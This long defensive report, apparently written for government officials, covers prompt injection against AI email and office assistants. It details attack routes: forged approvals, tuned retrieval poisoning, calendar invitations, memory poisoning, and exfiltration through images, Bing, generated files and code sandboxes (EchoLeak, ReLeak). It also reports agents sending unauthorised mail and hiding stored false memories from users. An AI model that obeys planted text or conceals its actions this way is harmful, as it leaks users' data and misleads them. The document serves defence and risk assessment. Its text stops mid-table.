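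The probe's measure of the model's confusion about the source also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded when confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Ye and colleagues measured the confusion before the model produced any output, so it is a more convincing cause than an explanation fitted afterwards.

Their account also helps explain why models with almost perfect scores on standard tests still fail against determined attackers. A model may refuse a planted command because it resembles attacks from its training, without identifying that the command came from an email. That resistance is little help against an attack that looks different.

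### The comparison with databases

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites pass what a visitor types to a database, using a command language called SQL. If the website's software pastes the visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type something that the database carries out as a command. This can expose or alter the whole database.

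The remedy is a parameterised query. The software sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database then treats that text as a value to look up or store, whatever it contains. Because this keeps commands and data separate, nobody has to recognise a malicious entry.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He called the comparison between the two dangerous. A database does different things with commands and data, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token, or piece of text, and has no separate operation for obeying instructions. Filters, special training and markings around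 the data are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its greater access on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage. In his view, an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without the model.

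OpenAI has acknowledged that it may never fully solve prompt injection, The Decoder reports. The company likened the problem to social engineering, in which fraudsters trick people. The Decoder objects to the comparison because organisations can train staff to resist fraud, whereas OpenAI has to find a technical fix for its own product.

Even a perfect separation would not fully solve the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, points out that people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working. The ambassador might ask her assistant to prepare a form by following the steps in a colleague's email. The assistant would then need a reliable way to decide which instructions in her mail it may follow, as well as a way to recognise instructions.

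### False claims of approval

A filter or a model can learn to notice an email that openly gives the assistant commands, because few ordinary emails tell the recipient's software what to do. A false claim that the ambassador has already approved something is much harder to recognise, because genuine office mail is full of true claims of this kind, and the wording may be identical. The assistant can't tell from the email alone whether she really gave her approval.

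In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) used 4,200 pairs of professional emails to test two filters that Meta built to detect prompt injection. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply or made an ordinary request. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A filter trained to spot claims of approval would presumably do better, but it would also flag true claims.

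The researchers then tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the emails. The user had asked only for a summary, but the model sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails with a false claim and 49.8% of those without one, so the claim made little difference. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, sending unauthorised replies to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

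By contrast, neither model sent anything when it read 4,300 injections of a more conventional kind, which people had written for a public challenge. The two tests are not quite comparable, because in the second the user had asked the model to flag suspicious content.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, sent an unauthorised reply in only 0.67% of 150 scenarios when tested with the original emails. The figure rose to 96.7% when a second AI model rewrote the emails and revised them after each failure, in three separate attempts of up to 15 rounds. The first rewritten email was enough in 61.4% of cases. In the typical success, Claude treated an approval asserted by the sender as if the user had given it. The best emails also worked without further changes in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

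The test favored the attacker, who knew the agent's standing instructions and got feedback after every failure. Those instructions also told the agent to send email whenever that seemed appropriate, without checking with the user first. The results show how badly an agent can do when it has to judge an approval alone. If an assistant asked the ambassador before sending, she would at least have a chance to refuse.

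Even when nobody is attacking, models misjudge what they are allowed to do. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. An ambassador's office could easily give the same instruction, though this test doesn't show that it would work against a deliberate attack.

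### Must every agent fall for it?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer an argument that no agent can fully escape the problem. It has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its circumstances, such as who is asking, whose information is involved and who has authorised it. They take this from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum.
2. An agent can verify some of these circumstances, but has to rely on what it reads for the rest.
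3. An attacker can sometimes fake the unverified circumstances so well that the agent receives exactly the same information as it would in a genuine case.
4. An agent that receives the same information in two cases must behave the same way in both, or at least act with the same probability.

Suppose the agent sends the requested reply with probability $p$. In the attack, $p$ is the chance that it does what the attacker wants. In the genuine case, $1-p$ is the chance that it wrongly refuses. The two chances of error always add up to one:

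$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

An agent that sends the reply 20% of the time obeys the attacker in 20% of such attacks and fails 80% of genuine correspondents. Changing the probability of sending, $p$, lowers one error rate but raises the other, and at least one of them is always 50% or more.

The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on how often the third premise holds. The formal theorem does not establish that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment. If the ministry's approvals carried a digital signature, software could tell a forged approval from a real one, and the theorem would not apply to that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but note that each method of checking covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing others. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

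The paper's title therefore overstates the theorem, which rules out only an agent that is both perfectly safe and perfectly helpful when it has to judge an unverifiable request from context. An agent that cannot send mail has $p = 0$. It never sends the attacker's reply, but it also never answers genuine correspondents, so the ambassador's secretary can answer them instead.

A read-only assistant is still partly vulnerable, because it might repeat a forged message's claims as fact. It can reduce this risk by attributing each claim to its sender and leaving the ambassador to decide whether to believe it.

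*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers the best reply to the argument. It predicts that persistent attackers will keep deceiving models, and proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. Software outside the model would check every action against a fixed policy before it happened. If the policy forbids sending the negotiating file outside the ministry, the software blocks the message without needing to know whether someone approved it. On this view, deceiving the model leads to a security failure only if a forbidden action takes place.

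A defence that stops the agent from relying on anything in an email can also block legitimate actions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email saying that the head of department has approved a travel refund. The defence will block the payment even if the approval is real. Supporters of such defences concede that someone also has to write the policy, which is difficult because an agent's task changes with every request and researchers don't yet know how to reliably turn an everyday request into exact rules.

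The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves recommend adding software that checks claims against reliable records. For an ambassador's outgoing mail, the case for a fixed policy is stronger. Holding a genuine reply for an hour until she approves it does little harm compared with revealing her fallback terms. But a fixed policy would do little to protect her from a false summary.

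### Getting into the search results

Planted text has no effect until the application fetches it. If the ambassador asks for a summary of the overnight mail, the application fetches every new message, including the attacker's. If she instead asks what the ministry has written about tariffs, the application searches her mail and gives the model only the best matches, so the attacker's message is included only if it ranks high enough against genuine correspondence.

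In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to get planted text retrieved. They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and added one malicious text for each question. Ordinary planted text never reached the top five results. Text tuned to match an expected question almost always did in most collections, and its success rate was usually above 80% in the hardest ones. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

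The size of a collection made no visible difference, but competition from many documents closely relevant to the question helped keep the tuned messages out of the top results. An ambassador's mailbox probably has plenty of such documents about her own talks, but that may not be enough. In a test on real email from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, the tuned messages reached the top five nearly every time. A cruder technique from earlier research always reached the top five in four of the five email tests.

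An attack could still fail after the agent retrieved the malicious email. An agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 98% of runs, but ran planted code to steal login keys in no more than 4%. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the theft succeeded in 80% of runs. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email that prompted it.

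The tests covered only search by embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They did not include systems that add keyword search or re-rank the results, either of which might keep the planted message out. The attacker also needs a good guess at which embedding model the target uses. Text tuned on one small model reached the top results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Guessing what the official will ask may be easier, since the subject of an ambassador's negotiations is often public.

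### Calendar invitations

An invitation can appear in a user's calendar before she has looked at it. Google Calendar can be set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Under the first setting, a stranger's invitation appears among the week's events. When the user next asks the assistant what is on her calendar, the application fetches the invitation's text along with the other events.

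Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used invitations, emails and shared documents to attack Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts. Their 14 scenarios included deleting events, sending out the titles of six meetings, locating the user, streaming video of them and opening the windows of their home. The attacker needed the user's email address, and the user generally triggered the attack just by asking an everyday question about their email or meetings.

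A stricter calendar setting would have stopped some of these invitations. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default, and note that the system may treat anyone the user has exchanged messages with as a known sender. This exception matters for diplomats, whose job includes corresponding with foreign governments.

The researchers also rated each threat, using a method from the car industry. They scored its likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors: the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time, and how much the user had to do. They then combined the average score with the severity of the worst harm. Ten of the 14 threats were rated high, very high or critical. The paper gives the share as 73%, although ten out of 14 is 71%.

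Google responded by adding more confirmations for sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and improving its detection of planted text. It told the researchers that all users had these protections before the research was published. Nassi and colleagues also reassessed the threats, assuming a set of defences that only partly matches Google's, and every threat's rating fell to medium or below.

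That second rating deserves some caution. It reflects the researchers' judgement that a successful attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months. The new likelihood score is

$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

and the category "unlikely" ends at 1.2. One more point on any factor would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return the theft of emails from medium risk to high. The rating also describes an ordinary user's enemies, such as a burglar or a jealous colleague. A foreign intelligence service can afford the experts, the processors and the months.

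### Stored memory

Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next so that the user does not have to repeat her preferences. Some edit these notes themselves and load them at the start of every session. If a planted message gets a false note into this memory, the note can influence requests unrelated to that message, even after the user deletes it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single email could plant false information in an agent's memory without the user noticing. They built 108 cases around a working mail server, each with one malicious message among harmless ones, and kept 56 of them for the final test. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false information, gave the user no sign of this in its reply, and behaved differently because of it in a later session.

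With GPT-5.4 running OpenClaw, a personal agent that works continuously, 87.5% of the attacks succeeded when the agent checked mail on a schedule and 75.0% when a user asked it to check. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's agent software, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. A model trained for the purpose wrote these emails. Five simpler, handwritten kinds of attack failed every time against both models, so a test that used only those would have made the agents look safe.

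The results probably overstate how often a false memory would change an agent's later behaviour. The researchers started with 200 candidate cases and kept only those where inserting the false memory directly had the intended effect on GPT-5.4. The agents they tested could also rewrite their own notes freely, which not every office assistant can do.

The attack was much easier to notice when the user simply asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The rate of complete success fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, though, the false information still entered the memory in 67.9% of cases. The ambassador would usually get a sign that something had happened, but would have to read the report closely and remove the entry herself.

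## How can information leave the mailbox?

An attacker who gets an assistant to obey a planted message still has to move the ministry's instructions from the ambassador's mailbox to somewhere the attacker can read them. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this kind of theft requires one system to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outward channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the assistant's environment.

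### The three conditions in an official's assistant

The ambassador's assistant meets two of these conditions just by doing its job, because it can search her private mail and much of that mail comes from people outside the ministry.

An assistant that can send email can send information out of the mailbox. So can one that loads images from the web or shows an official a link to click, though these routes are easier to overlook. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless". To load an image, for example, the assistant sends a request to a website, and the site's owner can read that request. If a planted instruction gets private text into the request, the text leaves the mailbox as soon as the request is sent.

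The route doesn't have to carry much, either. The ambassador's fallback terms might fit in one sentence.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. An assistant that can't open the ministry's instructions can't leak them. If the assistant reads nothing from outside, the attacker has no way to direct it. If no information can leave, the attacker can't see what the assistant found, even with complete control over it.

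Each option makes the assistant less useful. Organisations can configure Microsoft's Copilot to ignore external email, according to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, but a diplomat gets much of her important mail from other governments. Even then, a colleague might forward a stranger's message from an internal address. Keeping the assistant away from private data defeats the purpose of connecting it to a mailbox. For most officials, the outward channel is probably the easiest to give up, since the assistant can summarise overnight mail without loading anything from the web.

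Removing a condition is also different in kind from making the model harder to fool. Willison is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each of 20 different emails independently had a 5% chance of getting past such a product, the chance that at least one did would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

With no outward channel, the chance of theft by this route is zero however many emails the attacker sends.

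The conditions can be spread across several conversations, because a false note can stay in the assistant's memory until the assistant handles a private file. They can also be spread across several tools. Willison worries most about people who connect tools from different suppliers. One tool may read private files while another fetches web pages, and neither supplier is responsible for the combination.

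### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, which became public on 11 June 2025, is the first well-documented zero-click attack on an office assistant. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which some House staff now use. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, describes how a single email could make Copilot disclose an organisation's internal data.

The attacker in this scenario has no login at the organisation and can't put questions to Copilot. He can only send an employee an email, which has no malicious attachment for a scanner to find. When the employee later asks Copilot about her work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, even if she has never opened the email.

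Private information left the mailbox through an image in Copilot's answer. The program displaying the answer automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker. An administrator might reasonably have thought of Copilot as a read-only assistant, because it couldn't send email on its own.

Microsoft's three safeguards against this all failed. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, should have flagged the email as an injection but classified it as ordinary business mail. A filter should have removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some kinds of link. The browser was supposed to load content only from a list of approved sites. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch material from other sites on request.

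Aim Labs called the underlying failure an "LLM scope violation". Copilot was supposed to keep outsiders away from the organisation's internal data, but an outsider's text determined what Copilot did with that data. Permission checks didn't help because Copilot used only data the employee was allowed to access.

According to Aim Labs, the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, meaning the whole chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the organisation's Microsoft 365 data. For the ambassador, this could include any email or file that she could open and Copilot had retrieved. Aim Labs thought Copilot's default settings had very likely left most organisations at risk. An organisation could mark documents to keep Copilot from using them, although Copilot has since failed to follow confidentiality labels.

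An employee would have had little reason to suspect a theft. Reddy and Gujral write that it would have looked to her like a broken image or link, and nothing in the answer showed that an outside email had influenced it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Four months is a long time to leave open a flaw that one email can exploit, though Reddy and Gujral refer to "emergency patches".

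Microsoft says in its advisory that the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The Hacker News reported in *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) that the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft also told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers.

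The repairs seem to have focused on what could enter and leave the mailbox. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping certain links and images from incoming external mail, and reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Their first recommendation is to keep outside text strictly separate from internal documents in the model's input. One way to do this is to put labels around the outside text, but models don't follow such labels reliably.

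Nobody is known to have stolen anything with EchoLeak. Aim Labs' word for it, "weaponizable", is therefore more accurate than Reddy and Gujral's claim that it was the first known case of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to take data from a working product. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, saw it as an extended version of an attack researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. His list of earlier cases starts with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Google Bard, Slack and an earlier flaw in Microsoft Copilot. EchoLeak deserves its reputation mainly because the attack arrived by ordinary email and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

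### The cases since EchoLeak

Since then, researchers have found at least six more ways to get data out of assistants, most of them in Microsoft products. ReLeak takes up three rows because it consists of three separate flaws.

| Case | Product | What the victim had to do | Data at risk | Outward channel | Time from report to fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Use Copilot normally | Mail, files, chat history | Automatically loaded image | About 4 months | None |
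| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | ChatGPT's Deep Research agent | Ask the agent to go through her mail | Gmail messages | Web request from OpenAI's servers | About 7 weeks | None reported |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | Click one link | Personal data | Exchange with the attacker's server | 4 to 5 months | None reported |
| Copilot Cowork flaw, 2026 | Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Use a malicious add-on | Outlook mail, SharePoint files, chat history | Connection out of a sandbox | Unclear | None reported |
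| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click one link | Mail, calendar, files, login codes | Request through Bing | Unclear, fixed by disclosure | None reported |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Microsoft Copilot | Apparently open a link | Sensitive data, not specified | Unclear | Unclear, fixed by disclosure | None reported |
| ReLeak (images), December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Use Copilot normally | Anything Copilot could reach for the user | Image request through Bing | 12 to 16 weeks | None known |
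| ReLeak (documents), December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Use Copilot normally | The same | Background processing of a new file | 12 to 15 weeks | None known |
| ReLeak (code), December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Use Copilot normally | The same | Connection out of a sandbox | 4 to 7 weeks | None known |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks because most of the entries other than EchoLeak rest only on an absence of reports, and an attack that looks like a broken image would produce few reports. The EchoLeak entry rests on a statement from Microsoft, which can examine its own servers.

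ShadowLeak is the only case in the table that doesn't involve a Microsoft product. The security company Radware found it in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material on its own and writes a report. If a user had connected Gmail and asked for research on her own messages, a hostile sender could obtain the contents of those messages. The data left from OpenAI's computers instead of the user's, so a ministry that monitored only its own network would have seen nothing unusual.

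Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt*, an account by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, describes how one click on a genuine Microsoft link started the attack and how the attacker kept control after the user closed the chat. Most of the attacker's instructions came from a server after the first instruction, so the link didn't reveal what information the attacker was looking for. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. A ministry's licences for the office version of Copilot would not protect an official who used the personal version for work.

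PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a flaw in Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks. The attack began with a malicious Skill, a package of instructions that extends what the agent can do. The Skill could receive new commands from an attacker's server and send back anything the agent could reach. A ministry has more control over Skills than over incoming mail, because it can decide who may add them and check them first.

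CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

### SearchLeak and the value of a click

SearchLeak, a vulnerability that Varonis published on 15 June 2026, let an attacker take email, meeting details and private files from an organisation's Copilot search. Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that it also exposed the one-time codes that many services email to confirm a login. The victim had to click one link. The link led to Microsoft, so an official who checked its destination before clicking, as officials are taught to do, could still have been fooled. ThaiCERT, Thailand's government cyber agency, warned in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026)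 that phishing filters might have trouble detecting the link for the same reason.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium, while the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, gave it 7.5, which counts as high. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Microsoft lowered its score because the victim had to click, whereas the database assessed the flaw as needing no action from the victim. Varonis called the flaw critical. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft also called it critical, despite its medium score.

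The arithmetic behind the scores shows how much one click is worth. Both numbers fit version 3.1 of the standard scoring formula. For a flaw that an outsider can easily exploit over a network, and that exposes data without changing it, the formula reduces to about

$$3.60 + 4.57u$$

rounded up to one decimal place. Here $u$ is 0.85 if the victim need do nothing and 0.62 if she has to act. The results are 7.5 and 6.5.

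Every account of SearchLeak describes a click, so Microsoft's reading of the scoring rules seems better. But the formula lowers the score by the same amount whether the link goes to a genuine Microsoft address or an obvious fake, and a busy official is much more likely to click the genuine one. A ministry should probably treat SearchLeak as closer to a zero-click flaw than a score of 6.5 suggests.

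The score for one of the ReLeak flaws, in Copilot's code sandbox, rose from 7.4 to 8.6, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. The change may reflect a reassessment of whether the attack requires user action. Dropping that requirement would produce exactly this rise for a flaw that exposes data beyond the component where it starts. The other two ReLeak flaws had no confirmed public scores at the time of disclosure.

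### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team behind it also produced EchoLeak, and joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025. The attacks were research demonstrations. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato knew of no real attacks and no affected customers, and Microsoft had already fixed all three flaws on its servers.

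All three attacks began as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's defences against planted instructions didn't stop any of them. The attacks differed in how the data got out.

One attack sent data out through an image in Copilot's answer. When the user's browser loaded the image, Microsoft's search service Bing passed the data on to an outside server. Antipov points out that SearchLeak had used a similar route through Bing but had needed a click.

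Another method used the Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot can create. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and this processing sent the data out. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation with Copilot ended, even if nobody opened the file. The ambassador could have read her answer and gone into her meeting before anything left.

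The sandbox attack was the most direct. Copilot has a code interpreter, which runs small programs in a closed environment, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave this environment, but the researchers sent data straight from it to an outside server. People can also add the interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's tools. Nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to those agents, but a government that lets its staff build agents should ask whether it did.

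Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The sandbox fix came sooner, perhaps because the flaw contradicted a written promise and had a clear repair.

Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to dispute because Microsoft's assistant was compromised by the same kind of email 18 months later. Such flaws are also getting easier to find. Antipov reports that AI agents helped Cato's researchers by writing test cases, analysing Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt.

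### Ordinary features as exits

These exits are all ordinary features built for other purposes. Browsers load images to display pages properly, Bing fetches material from the web to run its search engine, and Microsoft's servers process new documents so that people can find and preview them. Each becomes a way to send information out of the mailbox when a planted instruction can influence what the feature requests.

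EchoLeak shows how a list of approved sites can fail as a defence. Microsoft's list included Microsoft's own services, one of which would contact other sites on request. Approving that service in effect approved every site it would contact. An administrator reviewing such a list therefore has to check what each approved service can reach.

Companies have usually responded to these discoveries by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison, who has followed such cases since 2023, writes that suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by "locking down the exfiltration vector". This repair is sensible because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement and Microsoft can apply it for all its customers at once.

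Each repair closes only the exit that someone has found. Microsoft closed EchoLeak's exit through Teams in May 2025, and a year later SearchLeak sent information out through Bing. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak too, but Cato found another route through Bing that summer. Meanwhile, Copilot gained the ability to create documents and run code, and both abilities turned out to provide new exits. In 2026 Willison was still adding to his collection of posts about the three conditions, which had reached 30.

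The table partly reflects which products researchers chose to test, so it is not evidence that Microsoft's assistant is the leakiest. Varonis found three of the cases and the team now at Cato found two. Both have concentrated on Copilot, an obvious target because so many organisations use it. Willison's list of earlier cases includes products from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and several others. A ministry that switched suppliers because of this record might be moving to a product that fewer people have tested.

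It is safer to block every route out of the mailbox at first and open only those that the official's work needs. An assistant that shows plain text, loads no images and makes no web requests would have blocked the image request that EchoLeak used to send data out. These limits wouldn't have been enough to stop ReLeak's document attack, in which Microsoft's servers sent the data, so the ministry also has to know which features run on the supplier's servers and whether it can switch them off. For the same reason, new features should be off by default.

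### Summaries that deceive the reader

Blocking every route out of the mailbox does not stop an attacker from misleading the ambassador with a false summary, because no information has to leave. Of Willison's three conditions, this attack requires only exposure to untrusted content.

Forcepoint's forged email thread and the phishing message that Barracuda analysed both relied on the reader's trust in the assistant. If the ambassador opened the original email, she would see an unfamiliar address, anything odd about the writing, and perhaps a warning that it came from outside the ministry. The assistant can leave all of that out of its summary and report the sender's claim in the same neutral prose it would use for a cable from her minister.

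A false summary can also lead to theft. If it directs the official to a fake login page and she enters her password, the attacker could read the mailbox without using the assistant.

Links in a summary deserve particular suspicion because they can also carry data out of the mailbox. Reddy and Gujral describe a simpler form of EchoLeak in which the data would have left only when the user clicked a link in Copilot's answer. An automatically loaded image made the click unnecessary. Blocking images would therefore have turned the zero-click attack back into a one-click attack, with the link presented by an assistant the user trusted.

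Showing the source of each statement would help the ambassador, but the model shouldn't be relied on to do this. In EchoLeak, the planted email influenced Copilot's answer and also kept Copilot from mentioning it. The application that fetches the messages has its own record of which ones the model received. It could list them beside the summary, with each sender's address and a mark next to those from outside the ministry, and no text in an email could make it leave one out.

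## How well do models and filters resist planted instructions?

The best AI models now obey planted instructions far less often than models did a year or two ago, and in some tests they almost never do. But a foreign intelligence service can send many messages and improve them as it goes. Many defences that stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list have failed against people who could make repeated attempts and refine them.

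### Training, marking, filtering and checking

An instruction hierarchy ranks a user's instructions above fetched text. Developers teach it by giving the model examples where the two conflict, such as a request to summarize an email that demands something else, and rewarding the model for following the user's request. Meta's SecAlign, for example, was trained on pairs of answers, one that ignored a planted command and one that obeyed it.

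The application can also mark the emails it fetches, using a technique from Microsoft researchers called spotlighting. The application puts the emails between markers that a sender can't predict and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. It may also replace the spaces between words with an unusual string, so that all of the email text looks different from the ambassador's request.

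A filter examines the email itself, preferably before the assistant does. The kind that needs the least computing power is a small classifier that scores each message and blocks those past a chosen threshold. A strict threshold catches more attacks but also holds back more genuine mail, which is a serious problem for an ambassador waiting for another government's reply. Another kind uses a second language model to judge the message, which takes more computing power. TaskTracker, a research tool, compares the internal activity of the assistant's model before and after it reads the email to see whether it has drifted from the user's task.

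In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a filter of this kind in Defender for Office 365, its email security service. When the filter identifies planted instructions with high confidence, it quarantines the message before an assistant can process it. The filter is on by default, but only for organisations with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5, so a ministry on a cheaper plan may not have it. Administrators can make exceptions if it blocks genuine mail, but they should do so sparingly, because an exception for a friendly embassy would also apply to messages from anyone who had taken over an account there.

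Microsoft's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate. Cato's researchers got their ReLeak emails past Copilot's own defences that same summer, though it is unclear whether the new filter was running in their tests.

AttriGuard, a defence built by He and colleagues, checks an agent's proposed actions rather than the wording of emails. When the model proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns the step with a version of the emails that keeps the facts but weakens anything that works as a command. If the model proposes roughly the same call again, the user's request was probably the cause. If it doesn't, AttriGuard blocks the call. For example, when an ambassador asks for free meeting times, a calendar search should appear again in the second run, but an attempt to forward negotiating instructions should not.

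This check roughly doubles the text the model processes and lowers the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by about 3%. It can't help if the ambassador tells the agent to carry out everything on a to-do list that a stranger can edit, because her request then covers whatever the stranger adds.

### A contest to fool an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant large test, a public contest. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. The user had asked only for a summary of recent mail or an answer to a question. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the planted email, the defence missed it, and the assistant sent the right content to the right address. At the hardest level, that content was a confidential profit forecast from another email,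 so that level tested data theft.

Participants knew which defence they faced and learned after every submission how far it had got. They could fail as often as they liked.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 submitted emails succeeded, or 0.8%. The defences caught another 21,400 that had made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted, so they stopped about 88% of the emails that would otherwise have worked.

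The 0.8% is a poor estimate of an attacker's chances, because it counts every failed draft by people who were still learning. It is more useful to ask how many teams got through in the end:

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average failures before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
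| Second model as judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All of them together | 16.6% | Not reported |

The share of teams is for the hardest level, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, while the average number of failures covers all levels. Teams varied widely around the averages, and some needed thousands of attempts.

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant send something, and the second model caught 99.4% of them. Yet almost a third of the teams that had tried to beat that model at the hardest level had succeeded. The teams' success rate is closer to what a ministry needs to know, though a supplier could honestly advertise the 99.4% figure.

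Microsoft's classifier did much worse in the replay. At a setting that flagged none of the harmless test emails, two versions caught 60% and 68% of the first-phase attacks, but only 42% and 49% of the second-phase attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that text classifiers struggle because genuine work email is full of instructions. Microsoft may use something better in its new email protection, but it has published no figures to show this.

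Stacking the defences helped a lot, partly because it is hard to fool both a filter and a model with the same message. Emails that escaped detection in the first phase made the assistant send something 4% of the time, compared with 19% for those the defences caught.

The organisers strengthened nearly everything for the second phase, and no team beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. This is the best evidence that layers of imperfect defences can hold against people who know about them. But the phase lasted only five weeks and left out the two levels in which the assistant had to search for the planted email. The organisers also made so many changes at once that nobody can tell which mattered.

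### Attacks on a working agent

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o-mini in the personal agent OpenClaw, with a live Gmail test account. It ran each of 50 email attacks once against each model. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text had influenced the agent and the harm had happened, for example if the agent had forwarded a summary of private mail to an outsider.

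| Model | Successful email attacks out of 50 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 20% |
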